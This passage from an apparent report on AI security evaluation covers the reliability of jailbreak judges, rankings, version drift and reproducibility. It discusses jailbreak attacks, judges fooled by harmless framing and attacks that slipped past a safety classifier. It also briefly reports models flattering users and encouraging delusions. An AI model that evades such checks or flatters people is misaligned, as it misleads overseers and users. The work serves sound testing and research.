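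Keyword rules remain common in the tools that security consultants use. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines Garak, a popular free program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports the success rates. About four-fifths of Garak's built-in judges are simple rules. Erez and colleagues ran 25 categories of attack on three models and scored the answers with both Garak's judges and a general AI judge. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the answers in six.

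Erez and colleagues used a third method, a more carefully instructed AI model, as the reference. It agreed with a human reader on 93% of a sample of 200 answers. In the unstable categories, Garak's own judges agreed with the reference on 72% of the answers, and the AI judge agreed with it on 89%. The simple rules did better than the AI judge in four categories. Replacing all the rules added only about $5 to the cost of a scan, so a consultant who publishes Garak's default scores has little excuse for not checking them.

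AI judges can also be unreliable on difficult cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialized safety judges with human labels on answers from attacked models, and found that the judges performed close to chance when half of the answers were harmful and half harmless. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. The near-chance result applies only to difficult cases because the researchers had people label only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The same judges would probably be much more accurate on a full set of answers.

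General chat models may be easier to mislead than judges trained for the task. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that adding harmless framing to a harmful answer, without changing the harmful text, reversed each tested chat model's verdict in 57% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 6.7% for a dedicated classifier. The paper recommends that testers publish their judge's precision (the share of reported successes that were real) and recall (the share of real successes that it detected), measured on a human-labeled sample.

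Small evaluations have an advantage in scoring because one person can read every answer. Forty prompts and two models produce only 80 answers, which can be read in an afternoon, while a laboratory with 30,000 answers has to rely on an automated judge for most of them. Scoring by hand is better if the reader does not know which model wrote which answer and a second person settles the doubtful cases.

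### Whether shared conditions make a comparison fair

Testers often defend a ranking by pointing out that every model faced the same conditions. Cisco, for instance, emphasizes that all 15 models in its 2026 study ran in the same harness with the same prompt sets. On this view, the absolute rates may be wrong, but the order is still right because the errors affect all the models alike.

The argument is sound if the judge makes the same errors on every model. Let *α* be a model's true attack success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

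*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

If the judge catches the same share *t* of successful attacks and wrongly flags the same share *f* of failed ones for models A and B, the expected difference between their measured success rates is (*t* − *f*)(*α*ᴬ − *α*ᴮ), where *α*ᴬ and *α*ᴮ are the true rates. For any judge better than guessing, *t* is larger than *f*, so the less secure model still has the higher expected measured rate. Suppose the true rates are 20% and 40%, and the judge catches 80% of successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures. The measured rates would average 24% and 38%, which preserves the order but shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to 14.

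The Oldenburg data fit this argument quite well. The table shows each model's average over the eight attacks, calculated from the published results. The judges gave very different rates and ranked the attacks differently, but all put the three models in the same order.

| Judge | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 86.8% | 73.5% | 44.8% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 27.5% | 17.8% | 14.8% |
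| Qwen3 with written criteria | 47.3% | 23.3% | 10.0% |

The defense fails when the judge's error rates differ between models. In the earlier example, two equally vulnerable models had measured rates of 46% and 60%. The judge must have caught 76% of successful attempts and wrongly flagged 16% of failed ones on the first model, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

Judges can be less accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful answer, but rarely made this error with other models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of a Gemma model's. If harmless framing misleads a judge, a model that tends to surround harmful content with cautions could also score better than it should.

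In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) shows that rewording the judge's instructions can change some models' scores much more than others'. Zhang collected six models' answers to the 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the answers under 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also tested, scored 1.6 points worse than GPT-4.1 under one set of instructions and 16.7 points worse under another.

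DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 sets of instructions and MiniMax M2 the lowest or joint lowest, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 changed places depending on the wording. Zhang had no human labels, so nobody knows which instructions gave the most accurate results. Most of the instability came from copyright requests, where the harmful share for all models combined moved by 39.6 points, compared with 3.5 for cybercrime. A security tester who leaves out copyright may therefore get more consistent judgments than Zhang did overall.

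The formula also gives a quick way to check whether a biased judge alone could have produced a ranking. If two models are equally vulnerable, the expected gap between their measured rates cannot exceed the larger of the differences in *t* and *f*. For the judge to explain the 74-point gap between DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview in Cisco's 2025 test, one of its error rates would have to differ between the models by at least 74 points, which is very unlikely, especially since people checked the jailbreaks. But the half-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 on single messages could arise if the judge wrongly flagged one more answer in every 180 from GPT-5.4 than from Claude Opus 4.5. Conley and Chang used the success labels already in Cisco's data without checking them again, so their study can't rule this out.

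Even with a perfect judge, the choice of attack can change which model looks safer. Maple and colleagues tried two attacks on Mistral-7B and on a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, using the same 100 requests and the same judge. The jailbreaking program described earlier succeeded more often against Qwen in all nine combinations of settings, with best rates of 75% against Qwen and 69% against Mistral. The other attack succeeded more often against Mistral. Its best rates were 81% against Mistral and 52% against Qwen, and its averages over 36 settings were 15.9% and 7.1%. Qwen may have resisted this attack because it could not follow the complicated instructions, in which case a more capable successor would lose that protection.

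A comparison can also mislead when a tester develops an attack on one model and then reuses it on others. In CAISI's test, the attack made for the model succeeded 70 percentage points more often than the strongest existing attack. Two equally secure models could show a gap that large if both received the same prompts but the attack was developed on only one of them.

Sometimes a known bias strengthens a result because it runs against the finding. Trajectory Labs optimized its attacks against an older Claude model, so they should have worked better on newer Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol, yet they succeeded far more often against Sol. The bias would not strengthen the result if Anthropic had already trained its newer models to resist whatever worked on the old one.

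When the direction is unknown, a tester can give each model an equal budget for attacks developed for it, or run at least two unrelated attacks on all of them. If the models' order changes between attacks, as it did for Mistral and Qwen, the results do not support a general ranking.

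## Version drift: when the tested system is no longer the deployed one

Even a fair comparison describes only the systems the tester ran, and buyers may be using something different by the time they read the results. Version drift is any change in a model, its safeguards or its harness after a test. In ordinary software, a security finding lists the affected versions, so users can check whether theirs is one of them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that users can't rely on this check for hosted AI models, because a provider can change the system without changing its name. They call a security claim "bound" if later readers can still use the name to identify the configuration that the evaluator tested. An unbound claim may have been true of some system, but nobody can reliably tell which one.

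### What can change under one name

A provider may change a model's weights without changing its name. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually flattering, and the company withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

A provider can also change the filters or instructions around a model without changing its weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

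Changes to the harness matter too, and Anthropic's August 2026 report on auto mode shows how to disclose them. A footnote gives the exact versions of both coding tools, Claude Code v2.1.205 and Codex v0.144.5, which were the latest public versions on July 17. It adds that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, the safeguard in Codex, the week before the report came out, and that this "could change the results". No attack in the report succeeded against three Claude models, while the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83%. The GPT-5.6 Sol figure may already have been out of date, even though the tested versions were only three weeks old.

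The choice of host also matters for open-weight models, which many companies host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes hosts that offer models under the same name but with different safety filters, input length limits, and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money). It concludes that the model name "is not a sufficient operational unit". A jailbreak rate measured on one host's copy of DeepSeek may therefore be wrong for another's.

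Buyers can cause drift themselves by training a model further on their own data (fine-tuning) or by changing its settings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes training a small reasoning model on medical advice. Even when three-quarters of the advice was subtly harmful, the model's answers to test questions looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that turns reasoning off to save money may therefore be running an untested system.

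### What a buyer can pin

Pinning means choosing one fixed version of a model instead of whatever the provider currently serves. Customers of commercial models usually do this by requesting a dated name. The version note in *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) is a good example for testers. It lists the models' names (such as gpt-5.6-sol-20260709 and claude-4.7-opus-20260416) and the company whose API served each one, and it records where reasoning was turned off.

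| What changes | Can a buyer prevent it by pinning? | How a buyer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind a commercial model's name | Mostly, while the provider still offers the dated version | Rerun saved prompts or track output probabilities |
| The provider's filters and system prompts | Usually not | Rerun prompts that should trigger them |
| The harness | Yes for software on the buyer's machines, no for parts on the vendor's servers | Check version numbers and release notes |
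| A host's copy of open weights | Yes, by running a downloaded copy | Compare the host's answers with those of a downloaded copy |

A company can hold only part of Claude Code's harness constant. It can stay on v2.1.205, but the filter that looks for hidden instructions runs on Anthropic's side, so keeping that version doesn't guarantee that the filter stays the same.

Pinning also carries a security risk. Providers sometimes change a model because someone has found a new jailbreak, and a customer who stays on the old version may miss the fix. Pinning is most useful for choosing when to update, so that the customer can test the new version first.

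### How much hosted models change

In the best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of chance, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, which a jailbreak test might have counted as an improvement. Random variation can't explain changes this large. When the researchers asked the same version again, its answers differed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

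Chauvin and colleagues object that the March and June models were explicitly different versions. The study therefore shows how much one release can differ from the next, but it is not evidence that OpenAI secretly altered a fixed version. This criticism is fair, but the change could still affect customers who asked for plain "GPT-4", because they got whichever version was current.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5's behavior reversed within two months. They studied long conversations with a simulated user who drifted into delusions or conspiracy theories, and compared their own tests from October 2025 with a benchmark run in August that used the same 14 opening prompts. In August, bad behavior such as flattery and encouraging delusions was roughly ten times as common as good behavior such as pushing back. In October, good behavior was more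 common by a similar factor. GPT-4o's results were about the same both times, so a difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the change.

The model's name was gpt-5-chat-latest, and "latest" means that the model behind the name will change. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched. An API test can therefore misrepresent the chat product even on the day of the test.

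To catch unannounced changes, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, every hour for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the averages from 24 requests with those from the next 24. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two averages for token *i*, and *m* different tokens appeared, the measure of change is

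*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*a*ₘ − *b*ₘ|) / *m*

They reported a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year.

They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a 35% chance of at least one within six months (1 − e^(−0.43)). Seven companies that host open-weight models had 34 of the suspected changes in a combined 31.5 years of tracking, about one a year per endpoint. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had the other three in a combined 11.3 years, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Lambda and Nebius, two of the open-weight hosts, declined to give details of the suspected changes, and xAI and another host, Fireworks, did not reply.

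The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and it works only where the provider reveals probabilities, as 23% of reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter did. It would also miss a provider tightening or loosening a separate filter that acts only on dangerous requests, because the reply to "x" would stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the general problem of detecting changes as a hypothesis test that an ordinary user can run, and aims to keep false alarms, missed changes and cost low.

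Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 "system fingerprints" from OpenAI for six model names over two months. OpenAI supplies these codes to help customers track the configuration behind an answer. None of the names, including the dated ones, was stable enough to identify a single configuration.

The two findings about OpenAI are compatible if most of the configuration changes barely affected the answers. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately ignored small shifts, while a fingerprint may change when the behavior does not. So a dated name is probably good protection against a large change in the weights, but it does not prove that a buyer is using the exact system someone tested.

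### Careful studies of old models

*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao, October 2025) reports a test of 1,200 harmful prompts, 200 per attack type, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Phi-2. It describes GPT-4 as OpenAI's most capable model "at the time of evaluation", but OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August. The description of the method doesn't give the test dates or say which dated versions of the GPT models were tested.

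One attack type, developed on Llama 2 and reused on the other models, succeeded on 17% of the prompts against GPT-4. With 200 prompts, the Wilson interval is 12% to 23%, about half as wide as Cisco's 50-prompt test could have given. But readers can't tell which version of GPT-4 the interval applies to, and the March and June 2023 versions already differed in how readily they answered sensitive questions.

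Press coverage can hide the age of the tested models. In July 2026 The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* reported on a comparison of "11 leading large language models" and named none of them. The study, *Large language models for vulnerability detection* (2026) by Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis, names them all. The two newest were Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, and the nine older ones included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Code Llama. Meta had released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, eight months before the journal received the manuscript and 19 months before the article appeared. The 19-month gap is close to the 569 days Gabashvili found typical for journal articles.

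Most of the results were older still. The nine older models' scores match those in the same team's June 2024 preprint, *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Android Application Vulnerability Analysis*. The preprint lists GPT-4 Turbo as gpt-4-1106 and the journal article lists it as turbo-2024-04-09, yet all 19 of its scores are the same in both. Two different versions would be very unlikely to match so exactly, so one of the published version numbers is probably wrong.

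The journal article also can't show how much newer models had improved. On the one set of 100 code samples that all 11 models examined, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 flagged every sample as flawed, while the nine older models flagged 53% on average. But Kouliaridis and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the newer models a more detailed prompt. As in Fort's first test, the samples also included no sound code, so the test couldn't reveal false alarms. Only the two newer models were tested on all four collections of code, so the finding that no model was best across different kinds of software rests on those two.

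### A small fresh test or a large old one

A quick test of the current model may be imprecise, while a large test of its predecessor may be precise about the wrong system. Suppose the true attack success rate is now *p*, and the update changed it by *d*. If the rate before the update was not very different, the expected squared errors are approximately

fresh test of *n* prompts: *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

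old test of *N* prompts: *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *d*²

If *p* is 20%, a fresh test of 50 prompts has a typical error of 5.7 percentage points. An old test of 1,200 prompts has a sampling error of only 1.2 points, but its result is also off by however much the update changed the rate. The fresh test is more accurate on average if the update moved the rate by more than about 5.5 points.

A new model release can easily change results enough to make a small new test a better guide than a large old one, as the 54-point drop between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test shows. A minor change to a provider's servers probably has a much smaller effect, and in that case the large old test is still the better guide.

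This calculation assumes that both tests used suitable prompts and an accurate judge. A crude keyword judge could easily skew the quick test's result by 20 points, and testing the current model would not make up for that. Older studies, such as the experiments with repeated attempts on the now obsolete Llama 2, also remain useful for questions of method.

### What to retest after an update

A working attack on the old version is a good reason to try that class of attack on the new one, but the old success rate may no longer hold. For example, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier with synthetic attacks and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the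 old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, so the old rate was out of date, but some attacks of these kinds still worked.

Rankings are even less durable than rates, because an update to either model can reverse them. If A's attack success rate is six points lower than B's, a four-point rise for A and a three-point fall for B would change the order. The 11-model study's ranking, with GPT-4 and Code Llama at the top, has also aged. In a 2026 workshop study summarized by the Berlin University Alliance, Claude Opus 4.6 came first, finding about 63% of vulnerabilities. The older study's general lesson has lasted better, since the newer study also found that performance varied considerably between models.

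A retest should include new prompts as well as the old ones, because a developer may have fixed only the published examples. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. It also proposes a simple measure of drift:

*D* = Pr(*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*))

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the kind of outcome that version *t* produces for request *x*, such as an answer or a refusal. Suppose 10 of a consultant's 40 attacks worked before an update and 10 work afterward, but only four worked both times. The attack success rate is 25% in both tests, but the outcome changed for 12 of the 40 attacks, so *D* is 30%. A company that had built its own defenses against the original ten would now face six new ones. *D* does not count changes within one kind of outcome, such as a vague harmful answer becoming a detailed one, so someone still has to read the answers.

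Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same version. If two runs of the old model differ on three of the 40 prompts, a difference of three after the update is not evidence of drift. The consultant should run the original test twice at the start, since the provider may have withdrawn the old version by the time anyone needs the comparison.

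## Reproducibility: whether a second test would agree

A skeptical reader can check a result by running the same test again, rescoring the saved answers, rebuilding the test from its description, or testing the same claim by another method. People call all of these "replication", but each confirms something different and depends on what the tester published.

### Four ways to check a result

Rescoring needs only the saved answers and a judge. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 876 harmful requests from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. An AI judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance, and its verdict varied among the 20 answers for 32% of the requests. When a second judge scored the same answers, the figure was 27.3%. Rescoring can show a judge's influence on the results, but not whether the model would give the same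 answers again.

To rerun a test, an outsider needs the prompts, code, settings and exact model version. If the results agree, the first was not a fluke, but a rerun repeats any mistake in the original design. Models can also make the same mistake every time. Snyk (2026), a security firm, had five configurations of Claude scan ten small programs five times each. In one program, all 25 runs reported a flaw that would let attackers insert commands into a database query, but the function they flagged only logged text and never reached a database.

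When outsiders rebuild a test from its published description and get the same result, their agreement shows that the result does not depend on some unreported detail of the original code. Several firms rebuilt tests around the bugs Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on cases that were already public and patched, while Fort gave smaller models isolated pieces of code. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that the two efforts challenged the idea that only Mythos could find such bugs, but did not dispute its overall performance.

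A failed attempt to reproduce a result is harder to interpret. When Semgrep gave GPT-5.4 the whole FreeBSD file, the model identified the right function in two of eight runs. At that success rate, a firm that tried once would report a failure three times out of four. The provider may also have changed the model since the original test.

Testing a claim by another method avoids the original test's flaws, but the new test may measure something else. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reviews conflicting evidence. GPT-5.5 performed comparably on benchmarks, and Mythos found only one low-severity bug in the cURL project, but Firefox and Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that Anthropic claimed a leap in two abilities, finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. A test of bug finding alone can't refute the claim about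 exploits.

| Check | What the tester must publish | What agreement confirms | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Full answers, judge's instructions and settings | The count is right for these answers | Whether the model would answer the same way again |
| Rerunning | Prompts, code, settings, model versions and dates | The result was not a lucky run | Whether the prompts or harness were faulty |
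| Rebuilding | A complete description of the method | The result does not depend on the original code | Whether it holds under other conditions |
| Another method | A precise claim and the conditions it covers | The claim holds beyond one kind of test | How far it extends to real use |

A lone researcher can publish enough for all four. For *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) ran each agent ten times and released the code, a detailed write-up and the agents' raw output. A run with Claude Opus 4.5 cost up to about $30, so others could afford to repeat at least part of the work.

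### How much results vary between runs

Larsen tested four small open models at four temperatures, using five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) at each temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer differed from the majority verdict on all 20 answers, across the four temperatures, about 7.5% of the time. When compared with the majority verdict on the five answers at the same temperature, it differed 1.3% of the time at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures.

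Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so misjudging 7.5% of prompts shifts an attack success rate by less than 7.5 points. Suppose a 50-prompt test contains five wrong verdicts, each equally likely to raise or lower the rate. The count of successful attacks would typically be off by about two, or four percentage points. If the tester drew 50 different prompts at random and ran each once, the Wilson interval already allows for this noise. But two honest runs of the same 50 prompts could still rank closely matched models differently.

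The majority verdict is also a poor standard for security, since an attacker who can ask again needs only one harmful answer. Larsen found that in 454 of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 answers fully complied. For half of these 454, an attacker could expect to succeed within about two tries. A tester who takes three samples should therefore publish how many times the attack succeeded, because the majority verdict would hide a single success.

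These figures come from small models and requests without jailbreaks. Stability depended heavily on the topic: fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts were the same for 89.3% of the requests for copyrighted text, compared with 22% of the hacking requests. Larger models can be inconsistent too. The internet company Cloudflare reports that Mythos Preview refused to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed to do the same research on the same code after the context of the request had changed. This may reflect sensitivity to framing more than chance.

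Attacks and judges also add randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chipmaker Qualcomm, ran four automated attacks on five open models. Changing only the attack's random seed usually moved the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, but by 50 in one setup. The judge's temperature had a larger effect. When the researchers required ten harmful verdicts in a row to count an attack as successful, one attack's success rate was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1.

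Monteuuis and colleagues found success rates 12 to 24 points higher when they counted a single harmful verdict than when they required ten in a row. Their conclusion that a single verdict inflates the rate goes too far, because ten in a row is a stricter definition of success. An answer that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time would pass the ten-verdict test only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the rate would fall even if single verdicts were right on average. The difference does mean that readers can't compare two success rates without knowing the judge's temperature and how many verdicts each tester required. The attacks ranked in the same order throughout.

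The study is also inconsistent about its number of prompts, a detail needed for replication. Its main text describes ten prompts, but an appendix calculates the confidence intervals from 1,000. Rates such as 86% and 32% are consistent with ten prompts run with five seeds each. If so, the intervals are much too narrow.

Some security firms consider how much results vary between runs. TrustedSec's *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* gave six models 100 attempts at each of eight challenges, because with ten attempts the difference between 10% and 30% is only two passes. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports F1 scores of 23.8% for GLM-5.3 and 23.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. F1 combines the share of a model's reports that were right with the share of real bugs it found. GLM-5.3 also scored three points below its predecessor,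 and Semgrep said it did not yet know whether that was a real decline or ordinary variation. If ordinary variation can shift a score by three points, the similar scores for GLM-5.3 and Opus could hide a real gap of about that size.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

At each step, a model computes a score for every token that could come next. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which should produce the same answer every time. But computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,010 if it adds the two fours first.

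A provider usually processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the resulting tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on the text before it, so the answers then diverge. The customer can't control the batch size because it depends on who else is using the service.

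Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two hosted models at temperature 0. Answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They avoided jailbreak prompts because these would have breached the provider's terms of service, so the test doesn't show how often a model that refused such a prompt would comply when sent it again.

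Larsen's results suggest that the wording changes much more often than the verdict. On Larsen's own hardware at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to 17.6%. The verdict changed on 5.1% of prompts for Llama and 9.2% for Qwen. At least nine of the 81 Qwen prompts with mixed verdicts had five identical answers, so some of the changes came from the judge, which ran at temperature 1.

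A single-message jailbreak test at temperature 0 will usually give about the same count when repeated. An agent that searches a large codebase is less predictable, because an early difference in a run can change which files it opens, and therefore which bugs it can find.

### Echo's three models and 121 issues

Echo's comparison of bug-finding models, published in November 2026, depends heavily on whether a second test would agree. The company ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. Of the 121 distinct issues left after filtering, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three. Echo's press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), concludes that attackers and defenders who use different models may be looking at different weaknesses.

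That conclusion needs a control that measures how much the results differ when the same model searches the same code again. Echo had no such control because each model ran only once per project (Smith, 2026, *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*).

Chance alone could produce Echo's numbers. Suppose one model had searched the code three times, and each run had the same probability *q* of finding each issue. The numbers of issues found by exactly one, two and three runs would be in the proportions

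3*q*(1 − *q*)² : 3*q*²(1 − *q*) : *q*³

If *q* is 1/6, the expected split of 121 issues is about 100, 20 and 1, which is what Echo reported for three different models.

This calculation assumes that every issue is equally hard to find, which is unlikely. Obvious bugs should turn up in most runs, so repeated runs of one model should overlap more. Snyk's repeated scans give some idea of how much. Of the 158 Claude findings that matched a list from Snyk's own scanning tool, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 in only one. The table gives a calculation of how the unmatched findings, the less repeatable group, would have divided if Snyk had made only three runs.

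| Comparison | Found in one run | Found in two | Found in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo, three models once each | 83% | 17% | 1% |
| Chance alone, *q* = 1/6 | 82% | 16% | 1% |
| Snyk, same model three times, unmatched findings | 55% | 22% | 23% |

Even Snyk's less repeatable findings overlapped much more than the findings of Echo's three models, which suggests that the models do differ. But Snyk's largest program had only about 380 lines of JavaScript, while one of Echo's libraries had more than 80,000, according to Mitchell. A model can read a small program in full every time but may go through a large one differently each time. Cloudflare found that a single run of its own bug-hunting tool caught only about half the bugs that several runs would catch. In a test described by DZone, the same prompt run three times on the same app found 3, 6 and 11 vulnerabilities. The most likely explanation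 of Echo's result is a mix of differences between models and between runs, in unknown proportions.

One of Echo's examples fits either explanation. Only Mythos found a flaw that can crash a service using the JavaScript package. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for another kind of attack. Either model might have found the flaw on a second try.

The overlap also depends on how the tester filters and groups the findings. All three models had flagged the same eight findings before filtering, which removed seven of them. Japan AISI's *AI Models Differ in the Vulnerabilities They Find* describes a similar test in which three models reported 15, 13 and 13 issues. It explains that the first model's total was higher partly because that model split similar problems into separate findings. A tester who merges such findings will usually see more agreement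 than one who counts a match only when the file and line are the same.

Rescoring Echo's findings would also be worthwhile, because GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits Echo used to check all three models' work. The models rated 55 findings as high or critical, and 31 kept that level after testing. Another validator might have confirmed a different set.

The evaluation had no repeat runs of the same model as a control, though two more runs of GLM-5.3 would have cost only about $44, at about $22 each. A better design would run every model several times and compare the overlap in bugs found by two runs of the same model with the overlap between runs of different models. If the overlaps were about equal, the claim that different models find different bugs would have little support.

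The answer also matters to a company's budget. Echo's researcher told Smith that another model will very likely find bugs the first one missed. Trying a second model makes sense under either explanation, but another run of the first model might do nearly as well. Three runs of GLM-5.3 would cost about $66, while running every model once cost about $355. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the security firm Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 known vulnerabilities. Pooling each model's three runs substantially improved coverage for most of the models.

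### Publishing the prompts or withholding them

Outsiders can't yet rerun Echo's test, because Echo is withholding the projects' names while their maintainers work on fixes. Japan AISI says it is essential to record which model a tester used, when, and under what conditions, but it doesn't name the models or the software in its article.

Publishing everything in a test lets other people find its mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues needed to read the prompts to show that many of the "harmful" ones were harmless. But attackers can reuse a published jailbreak that still works. Developers may also train on published prompts, deliberately or by accident, which makes later models look safer than they are.

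A tester who withholds the material asks readers to trust that the published examples are typical. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that Anthropic had shown "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" without reporting how often Mythos wrongly flagged sound code.

A tester who finds software bugs can wait until a fix is available and then publish. This works less well for jailbreaks, which may have no complete fix, and the tested model may be obsolete by the time publication is safe. A tester can also publish cases that are too recent for the models to have seen. The nine bugs in the test by "I've done some things" are public, but according to the post, all of them probably came to light after the tested models' training data ended. Newer models may have seen these bugs in training, so the tester has to keep finding new ones.

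Outside reviewers can also check a sample of material that the public can't see. Anthropic collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in open-source projects, and external firms reviewed 1,900 of them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 1,726 of those reviewed, or 90.8%, were real. If the reviewed findings were a random sample, the share of real vulnerabilities in the whole collection would be between about 89% and 92%. If Anthropic sent the firms the most convincing findings first, the share among the other 21,119 could be much lower.

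Item-by-item results help even when the items stay private, because readers can compare models prompt by prompt. However, the table of results has to be fairly complete. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page has a grid of ten AI agents and 24 security tasks, but only 28% of the cells contain a result. If those cells were scattered at random, two agents would both have results on only about two tasks.

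A tester who withholds the prompt file can still publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. A reviewer who later receives the file can use the hash to confirm that it is unchanged.

Some testers publish part of a prompt set and keep the rest private. If a later model does much better on the published part, it may have trained on those prompts. A small test has too few prompts for this comparison to work well. With 40 prompts split evenly, a gap at least as large as five successful attacks on the published half and ten on the private half would arise by chance about 19% of the time. The consultant would learn more by giving all 40 prompts, with the saved answers, to another tester who agrees to keep them private.

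## Independence from the developer and from other studies

A test is independent of the developer if the developer did not control it, and independent of another test if the two are unlikely to have the same errors. A second tester who reruns the consultant's 40 prompts is independent of the models' developers but not of the consultant, because a bad set of prompts would mislead both testers.

### Who pays, who designs the test and who can stop publication

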